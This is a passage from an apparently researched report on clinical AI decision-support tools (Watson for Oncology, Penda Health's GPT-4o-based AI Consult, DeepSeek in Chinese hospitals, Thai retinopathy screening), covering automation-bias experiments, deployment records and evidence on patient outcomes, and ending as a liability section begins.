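When the physicians saw the recommendation, the share who chose exactly that plan rose from 8.0 to 26.8 percent. The rise was about as large for poor advice as for good, so the physicians weren't simply good at spotting bad recommendations. But when the advice was poor, many others chose a plan one step away from it, such as one with slightly more fluid, and these neighboring plans were often optimal. Several physicians wrote that disagreeing with the model had made them think harder about the patient.

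This kind of adjustment works when the model's mistake is a matter of degree. A doctor can choose a fluid dose one step above or below the recommended one, but there is no intermediate option between surveillance and chemotherapy.

Two other groups of physicians saw displays closer to Watson for Oncology's colored list. One group saw two or three options to consider, like Watson's green and amber entries, and chose an optimal plan in 47.9 percent of decisions, about the same as without advice. Some were frustrated by opposing suggestions with similar confidence. The other group saw only options to avoid, like Watson's red entries, and chose an optimal plan in 42.9 percent of decisions. When the model wrongly listed good plans as options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. A red label in Watson could similarly steer doctors away from a treatment that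 is standard in their own country.

### Ignoring good advice

In the dermatology study, physicians missed 61 correct answers by ignoring right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance was the larger problem, although most concern about these systems is about over-reliance.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and another only conventional resources. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

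Newer models have produced clearer gains. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. Each physician worked on two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans were better when AI was available, but physicians often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.

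If the physicians had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own answers. Those who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average.

The scoring may exaggerate this problem. It penalized plans for every appropriate step they left out, including advice to the patient and follow-up appointments. A physician may consider some of these steps too obvious to write down, while a language model tends to list everything. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge that physicians and models may not have treated all of these steps as part of the task.

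*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions, given as probabilities, didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it used much of the same information they did, so they would tend to read too much into its agreement with them.

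According to studies cited in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists more often ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while wrong advice more easily misleads novices. The paper adds that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Without that feedback, clinicians who made either mistake would go on treating the AI's advice as before.

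### Experiments with scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how well experience protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

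| Readers | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. As in the Pakistan study, this study compared right advice with wrong advice, so the gap includes any help from the right suggestions. The 12 images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate than the other 28, which would widen the gap.

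A suggestion that nothing is wrong may be especially dangerous. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the share of cancers the median reader detected dropped from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly marked them as normal. With this advice, readers also searched less carefully, looking at these cases less often and for less time, so telling them to trust their own eyes would not have been enough.

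Doctors also accept wrong advice from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate under either label. Part of what these experiments call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept a second opinion.

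When a system is accurate on the cases it is given, its mistakes can cause very little harm overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined tissue with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6 percent of the total), and in 12 of these (0.2 percent of the total) the pathologist had adopted the AI's mistake. Because the total includes the many observations where the AI was right, these percentages don't show that pathologists would resist the mistakes of a less accurate system.

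*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used the planted errors most like those of a badly transferred model. The researchers showed nine cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

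The biased models made systematic errors. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A model could learn such a rule by accident from unrepresentative records.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their judgments. Predictions from the accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while those from the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The loss was nearly four times the gain, so a hospital whose clinicians saw both kinds of prediction equally often would have had more accurate judgments without AI.

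### Advice on cancer treatment

There is much less evidence on cancer treatment. In the New Jersey study by McNamara and colleagues, oncologists chose treatments for breast cancer patients, then chose again after seeing Watson for Oncology's options and data on how doctors had treated similar patients. Breast cancer specialists changed 6.4 percent of their decisions, while the study's ten "novices", oncologists who mainly treated other cancers, changed about 39 percent.

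The novices chose a green or amber option in 75.5 percent of cases before seeing the advice and in 95.3 percent afterward. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the system improved the novices' decisions, but they measured improvement by agreement with the system itself. The figure would also have risen if the novices had copied bad advice.

A comparison with the specialists suggests that the novices followed the system too readily. After seeing the advice, the specialists chose a green or amber option in only 88.5 percent of cases, about seven points less often than the novices. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three specialists rejected the system's options and kept their own choices after seeing the advice. If both groups saw a similar mix of patients, some novices must have accepted advice that a specialist would have refused. Most of the novices' changes may still have been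 improvements, since they had started further from the specialists' level of agreement with the system.

Xu and colleagues (2020) had ten oncologists choose treatments for 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients before and after seeing the system's options. The oncologists changed their decision for 105 patients (5 percent). They cited the treatment options the system offered as the reason for 63 percent of these changes. In another 23 percent, the system had drawn their attention to something about the patient.

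The share of decisions that followed the American NCCN guideline rose by only 0.5 percentage points, or about ten patients. Most of the 105 changes must have canceled each other out or made no difference to whether the decision followed the guideline. The low rate of change could mean that the oncologists ignored good advice, or that they were right to be skeptical, since they attributed a third of their disagreements to the system departing from that guideline.

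Results from other software give a rough idea of how often a changed decision is better. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* describes a program that turns three sets of breast cancer guidelines into decision rules. When tumor board clinicians changed a decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75 percent of cases.

### Do the usual remedies work?

**Explanations.** In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explaining a model's output to clinicians did not clearly help them notice faulty reasoning. Half of the clinicians saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. For some elderly patients, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia. The biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps and by 11.3 points among those who did not, a difference that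 could easily be due to chance.

Explanations add little even when the model is good. In a study covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy without AI, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

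*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests a reason. Participants who got explanations made better use of the AI's advice overall, but they did so by following it more often, without becoming better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions of the display, participants overrode about 28 percent of the right advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. Following the AI more often helped because it was right in 75 percent of trials, and would do harm where the AI is usually wrong.

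In the dermatology study, physicians adopted correct advice from CORA in 77 percent of cases when they thought a cited passage supported it, compared with 34 percent when they thought none did. But they also abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 otherwise. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the direction of influence is uncertain. Physicians may have read a passage more generously because they already found the answer convincing.

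*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested the most promising remedy, which is to warn physicians that advice may be wrong. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians without these cues, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

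The light reminds physicians to be careful and also adds assessments from three other models. It should work well against an error that a researcher has planted in one model's answer, since the other models are unlikely to make the same error. But if all the models were trained mostly on American sources, they might all rate American advice as suitable for a Dutch patient, and the light would be green.

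The Pakistani physicians had spent 20 hours learning about language models and still did worse with flawed advice. Such a course therefore doesn't fully protect physicians, but the trial can't show whether it helps, because both groups had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes an earlier trial in Pakistan with 60 physicians, who were also all trained before being divided into groups. A fair test would randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give them all the same flawed advice.

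In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing users how likely each output is to be correct, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities but did not improve on average. Probabilities can also mislead in a new population, where the model may be poorly calibrated.

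A doctor who commits to a decision before seeing the advice has examined the patient's details without its influence. The order may also matter to a jury if the patient later sues. But the dermatologists and the New Jersey novices all decided first, and many still switched, sometimes to wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second. One clear benefit of deciding first is that it leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which the hospital needs to measure how often advice changes a decision and whether the changes are improvements.

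### How planted errors differ from a foreign guideline

None of these experiments took its wrong advice from another country's guideline, so they can only suggest how often clinicians would notice such advice. The planted errors are wrong in any country, so a radiologist can recognize them from general medical knowledge. But the fluorouracil that Watson for Oncology recommended for the Dutch test patient with kidney disease was acceptable under the American guideline, and a doctor would have to know the Dutch rule to object.

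Such advice also comes with better evidence. When CORA was wrong, its citations could only seem to support the answer. Someone who checked the source behind American advice would find a real guideline that recommends exactly that treatment. The dermatology results suggest that this would make the advice harder to resist, particularly if the screen doesn't name the country. (Chanda and colleagues deliberately hid the titles of the guidelines from their physicians, so that the reputation of a source wouldn't influence them.)

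Other differences make foreign advice easier to catch. It is wrong in the same way for every patient of a certain type, so doctors who use the system for months can learn the pattern and warn colleagues, whereas the participants in Jabbour's experiment saw only three biased predictions each. Doctors can also check the advice against a local guideline. Specialists who apply the guideline every week will probably notice a departure immediately, as the Korean boards would if the system advised radiotherapy after stomach surgery. General doctors in small hospitals, the users the Manipal researchers had in mind, are less likely to notice.

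The advice was also wrong unusually often in the experiments, for 30 percent of the later mammograms and half of the cases in Pakistan. Frequent errors may put participants on guard, in which case clinicians would catch a smaller share of errors in practice, where they are rarer. In trials in working clinics, though, doctors can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, which they can't do with a written case.

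Researchers could test the effect of foreign advice by choosing patients for whom two national guidelines differ and randomly assigning doctors to receive advice based on their own country's guideline, advice based on the other country's, or no advice. Comparison with the group given no advice would show how much harm the foreign advice did, and including both specialists and general doctors would show which of them need protection from it. Bergamaschi and colleagues' 731 cases already provide much of the material.

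## What happened when hospitals used these systems

How closely doctors followed Watson for Oncology depended largely on whether their hospital had cancer specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists, and its doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time, according to STAT's 2017 investigation in Scientific American. The investigation also describes Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, where oncologists compared the advice with their own plans. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, the system recommended a chemotherapy they had already chosen. One of the oncologists found the attached articles reassuring but learned nothing new from the recommendation.

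The Mongolian account comes from Nan Chen, who ran the Watson program at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok and whose company owned most of UB Songdo. Chen thought the patients were benefiting, because generalists with little or no cancer training would otherwise have chosen their treatment. That is plausible, but the Bumrungrad panel later rejected about a quarter of the system's green options for patients in Bangkok. If the advice was unsuitable that often in Mongolia, nobody at UB Songdo would have had the training to notice. UB Songdo also used a version that Bumrungrad had adapted for Thailand, with Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer. STAT gives no figures on how the Mongolian patients fared.

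Bumrungrad's own oncologists had little use for the adapted version. According to Chen, they saw no point in teaching the system their treatments and then having it recommend those treatments back to them. Localization therefore helped these oncologists least, although they could check the advice and the doctors who needed it most could not.

Specialists elsewhere often rejected the system or used it selectively. The Copenhagen hospital dropped it after testing it, and researchers told STAT that Dutch hospitals had not signed up because the system relied too much on the preferences of a few American doctors. Taipei Medical University's cancer center follows American guidelines and expected the advice to be useful, but it often gives patients lower doses to limit side effects. In South Korea, researchers reported in 2017 that national insurance did not cover the treatment the system recommended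 most often for breast cancer.

The recommendations came from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, but some users also misunderstood this. A medical director at Jupiter told patients they were getting a "worldwide consultation". The head of Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, believed that the system held information on how doctors around the world treat colon cancer. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health business, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. A doctor who thinks the advice reflects a global consensus has less reason to check it against a local guideline.

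IBM replied that hospitals could customize the system for local practice, drugs and costs, and that it had assembled a group of international advisers. Memorial Sloan Kettering pointed out that it supplied the system with European as well as American journals. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the journals did not determine the recommendations.

### Why hospitals bought it

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products, sometimes plus consulting fees. At Manipal in India, Somashekhar wanted help with the caseload because for every case the tumor board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Uhn Lee, who ran the program at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, told STAT that artificial intelligence would reach every field of medicine anyway, so the hospital might as well start early.

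Lee also valued the system's effect on the doctors. At Gil, patients sat in a room with five doctors and a large screen showing Watson's output. Junior doctors could point to the survival figures beside a treatment, which made it harder for a senior colleague to insist on another one. This is a benefit where seniority would otherwise decide, but it helps the patient only if the treatment they point to is the better one.

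A doctor at Jupiter gave IBM a blunter reason for buying the product: "We bought it for marketing and with hopes that you would achieve the vision." The doctor also said the hospital couldn't use it for most cases.

None of these reasons depended on proof that patients would do better. Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer until August 2017, thought a trial before sale was unnecessary and compared the system to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomized trial. The comparison is poor because someone who jumps without a parachute will almost certainly die, whereas most patients at these hospitals would still have had a treatment plan from an oncologist or a tumor board without the system. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought IBM should have had to prove safety and effectiveness first. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean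 investor and researcher, said IBM hadn't done so because regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require a trial, and a disappointing result would have hurt a product already on sale.

Korean hospitals reported that patients liked the system. Gil said patients and staff had reacted positively after its first 85 cases, according to Nation Thailand, and Lee said patients appreciated a printed packet of treatment options and articles to study at home. Konyang University Hospital reported high trust and satisfaction among its first 279 patients, according to Korea Biomedical Review. These hospitals were promoting the service, and patients can be pleased with a consultation without knowing whether the treatment was right.

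Konyang also found only 50 percent agreement for stomach cancer and took this as a sign that its doctors were ahead of Watson. That may be true, since stomach cancer is much more common in Korea than in the West, but the figure comes from 12 patients and the hospital did not compare outcomes.

### IBM's internal documents

*IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (STAT, 2018) described slides that Norden had presented in June and July 2017 and that circulated widely among Watson Health's managers. IBM's medical specialists and its customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Norden mostly blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented cases, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. The number of cases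 ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, which could cover only a tiny share of the possible combinations of patient attributes.

In one example, the system recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding and carries a prominent warning against giving it to such patients.

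Norden also acknowledged in his slides that the New York doctors' recommendations sometimes differed from the American NCCN guidelines, as Chinese clinicians had found. Some of the advice that hospitals abroad took to be standard American practice therefore reflected the practice of a single hospital.

The most damaging material in the slides concerns the evidence IBM used to sell the product. Norden publicly called the high agreement rates reassuring, but he told managers that the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and that a rigorous study might be embarrassing or seriously harm the business. Meanwhile, an IBM web page dated February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases", and a senior vice president said in 2018 that the system had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's patient data.

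IBM replied that it had used customer feedback to improve the product and had released 11 updates in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. It called the system's options safe and said the treating doctor must still make the decision.

The hospital's reply about testing, as quoted by STAT, covers only that one recommendation, but Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* applies it to all the unsafe examples. STAT found no mention of harmed patients in the parts of the slides it saw. But as of 2017 IBM had published no study of how the system affected patients, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety.

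Memorial Sloan Kettering's better defense of the invented cases was that old records reflect old standards of care, while doctors who write new cases can include treatments that few past patients received. Jonathan Chen of Stanford accepted that invented cases might work but wanted evidence that they resembled real patients. Norden proposed either adding more cases, with a statistician setting the minimum, or basing the advice on each country's guidelines and marking Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences separately. The second option would have dealt with much of what the Dutch researchers found.

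### Physicians' experience in five countries

*Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani et al., 2022) reviewed doctors' experience with Watson for Oncology in Brazil, China, India, South Korea and Mexico. IBM funded the work and employed some of the authors, and the paper's tone is favorable.

The most detailed results come from 51 Chinese oncologists. They rated the system 8.1 out of 10 for teaching them about the evidence and 7.7 for help with the literature, but only 6.4 for decision support, which is what IBM sold it for. Two thirds wanted it to include locally available treatments. Oncologists in Mexico found it very useful for comparing options but departed from its advice because of cost and because it did not follow Mexican guidelines. They thought it would be most valuable to trainees and to clinics without enough specialists.

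A tumor board in India changed its decision in 136 of 1,000 cases after seeing the system's information. The system had supplied evidence on newer treatments in 55 percent of these cases and information about the patient's genes or physical characteristics in 30 percent. Emani and colleagues see this as a sign that the system could improve outcomes, but they report no evidence that the new plans were better.

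At Manipal, collecting the data for a patient whose cancer had not spread and entering it into the system took 20 minutes at first and 12 minutes after ten cases. Metastatic cases took five to seven minutes longer.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has produced much better evidence on an imported system. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and an internship. In February 2024, Penda added AI Consult to its patient record software. The tool sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns the model's comments.

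Clinicians had to click a button to use the first version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians practicing in Kenya reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. Penda had not yet supplied the model with Kenyan guidelines, but the reviewers judged that 99 percent of its answers fully or mostly followed them. Some of its mistakes were specific to the setting. It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although such readings are ordinary in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level. It also read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

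The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8 percent). An earlier audit by Penda's quality team had found none in 99 cases. At a rate of 7.8 percent, that audit should have found about eight, so Penda's staff probably applied a more lenient standard. A hospital that relies only on its own staff to check a tool they helped introduce could miss harmful recommendations in the same way.

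Harmful advice ended up in the final notes in 67 of the 115 consultations (58 percent). By contrast, clinicians reduced a risk in their own first notes in only 118 cases and left it in place in another 362 where the model had given helpful guidance, so they used the good advice about a quarter of the time. (The paper's figure of 22 percent also counts cases where the model gave no helpful guidance.)

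The comparison is not quite fair, so it may not mean that clinicians preferred bad advice. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases and found that in most, the model had missed or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who changed nothing would count as having followed the harmful advice in those cases, but as having ignored the advice when it was good. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm.

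### How Penda adapted the tool

Penda rebuilt the tool before testing it further. The second version runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a section of the notes. It shows a green light if there is no concern, a yellow alert for a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to open, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

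Penda adapted the tool only by writing instructions for the model, without retraining it. The instructions described Kenya's pattern of disease and the clinics' resources, summarized local guidelines and Penda's own protocols, and gave examples of what should trigger each color. Early feedback from clinicians helped stop the tool from asking for tests the clinics couldn't do. Some users still wanted better coverage of Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure.

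*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with the tool (57 in total) or without it (49 in total). The tool ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have shown. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

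Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 percent. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* cautions that such unusually high starting rates may exaggerate the improvement. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with a kappa of 0.22 for treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

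The alerts made little difference until Penda's managers intervened. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told users how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it. Consultations with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

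Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. Both deaths might have been preventable. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The tool had raised several red alerts in the background, but the clinician was not shown them. The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with a low oxygen level. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen early in the study, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's review found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

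### The randomized trial

In the first comparison, patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly do better. About eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of them were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, so their behavior was also a poor guide to the quality of care.

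Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger study of outcomes between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

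Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

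WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports an adjusted 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, but the raw rate did not fall. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told the reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 percent. The trial's results make an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller benefit is still possible.

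Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. However, the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, including whether to use antibiotics for fever, whether to use malaria drugs, and whether to diagnose high blood pressure. The tool may have improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. The raters in the earlier study also worked only from the notes, which were longer when clinicians had the tool. A rater may rate a well-documented decision higher even if the patient received the same care.

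The tool certainly helped some patients. WEMU describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a congenital heart defect. Such cases are too rare to show up in a trial of this size.

Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice in the trial. The same six physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and did not follow the rest. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28 percent of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, Penda gave clinicians no extra encouragement to act on alerts, which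 may have weakened the tool's effect. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so a newer model might do better, but clinicians would still have to act on its advice.

Other African projects are at an earlier stage. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* covers 550 newborns at four facilities in rural Kenya. Experts rated 75 percent of the recommendations correct, 15 percent partly correct and about 10 percent wrong, even though developers had built the assistant around national protocols. In Uganda, the health ministry first ran a system for interpreting fever cases without showing its output to village health workers, according to iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*. The project reported very high agreement with the workers but gave no figures. Supply shortages, faulty devices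 and unreliable internet connections caused problems that a better model would not solve.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals adopted language models much faster than researchers could test them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. On February 10, the first of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals announced that it was using the model, and 32 more did so within a month. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched these hospitals' websites and social media accounts up to late June and found 58 deployments at 48 of the hospitals. Hospitals intended 60 percent of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 40 percent to recommend treatment.

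Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned any testing before use, and 13 gave results. None explained how the hospital had tested the system or on which patients. Five named a risk and a way to deal with it. Jiang and colleagues also found 27 published studies of DeepSeek in medicine, but none tested a version deployed at any of these hospitals. The median study used 21 cases.

A doctor could not have learned from what a hospital published how often the model was wrong there, and more than half of the announcements did not name the model's version. But announcements are publicity, so a hospital may have tested the model carefully without mentioning it, and practice may have improved since June 2025.

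Hospitals adopted DeepSeek for more practical reasons than they had for Watson. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, so a hospital can run a copy on its own computers and keep patient records inside the building. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* names this and the low cost of adapting the model as DeepSeek's main attractions. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* adds the hope of faster diagnosis and better use of resources. A hospital with its own copy can also choose when to update it, which users of Watson for Oncology could not do. But the hospital has to test its own version, because another hospital may have adapted the model differently.

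DeepSeek was developed in China, where these hospitals are, but that doesn't make it suitable for every patient there. Similarly, Watson was trained in New York, yet its advice for a patient with severe bleeding would have been unsafe even for a New Yorker.

*Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* describes a patient who showed a doctor an answer from DeepSeek and doubted the diagnosis because the doctor's reply also came from DeepSeek. Other patients asked why they needed a doctor at all.

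### Eye screening in Thailand

An older project in Thailand shows that testing on past records is not enough. Google built a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It performed well on archived images from Thailand's national screening program, and nurses began using it in clinics in late 2018. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the program could not grade 21 percent of 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were too bright. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting. Patients whose images the program rejected had to see a specialist even if their eyes were healthy, which could mean a long journey and a day off work.

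Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The program detected 91 percent of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 85 percent for the retina specialists who checked its readings. The study measured accuracy and did not examine whether fewer patients went blind.

### Careful and careless adoption

| | Tested locally before use | Who could override it | Errors recorded | Outcomes measured |
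|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | At some hospitals, such as Copenhagen | The doctor, though UB Songdo had no oncologist | IBM collected complaints but did not publish them | Rarely |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Yes, with an audit and trial runs | The clinical officer | Yes, through alert logs and safety reports | Yes, in a randomized trial |
| DeepSeek, top Chinese hospitals | 36% of announcements mention testing | The doctor, where it only assists decisions | Unknown | None in the announcements |
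| Eye screening, Thailand | Yes, on past images | Retina specialists, in the later study | Yes, by researchers | Accuracy, but not loss of sight |

Doctors could override the advice in nearly all of these cases, so the right to override did little to distinguish careful adoption from careless adoption. Doctors at UB Songdo lacked the knowledge to use that right well. At Penda, clinicians rejected advice easily and often wrongly. The larger difference was that Penda recorded what the tool advised and what the clinician did next. Its managers needed those records to know that clinicians were ignoring the alerts.

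Local expertise, as in Copenhagen, and a definite problem to solve both made hospitals more critical of these systems. Penda, for example, wanted fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment, which it could count. A hospital that buys a system to attract patients or keep up with a trend can achieve that aim without checking the system's advice. After the Watson revelations, Advisory Board suggested that, before committing, hospitals ask which outcome they want to improve, whether the product has worked for similar patients, and whether the vendor can demonstrate it on the hospital's own data.

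Penda did most of this voluntarily, because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its responsibility. Penda also had advantages that many clinics lack, including electronic records since 2017, a quality team and outside funding for research. The model cost about four cents per patient in the trial, so a poor clinic could afford its advice without being able to afford staff to check it.

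A clinic network of Penda's size could not easily recruit 139,000 patients, so hospitals would have to pool their results to learn whether such a tool improves patients' health. Each hospital could still count ignored alerts, as Penda did, but the count can be misleading if managers simply try to lower it. Clinicians under pressure to resolve every red alert would also follow the few that are unsafe, so someone with clinical training has to review a sample of the alerts.

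## Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects the advice

Software is not a legal person, so a patient harmed by its advice must sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer. The usual claim is negligence, which requires the patient to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm. A treating doctor clearly owes the patient a duty, so most disputes are about breach and causation.

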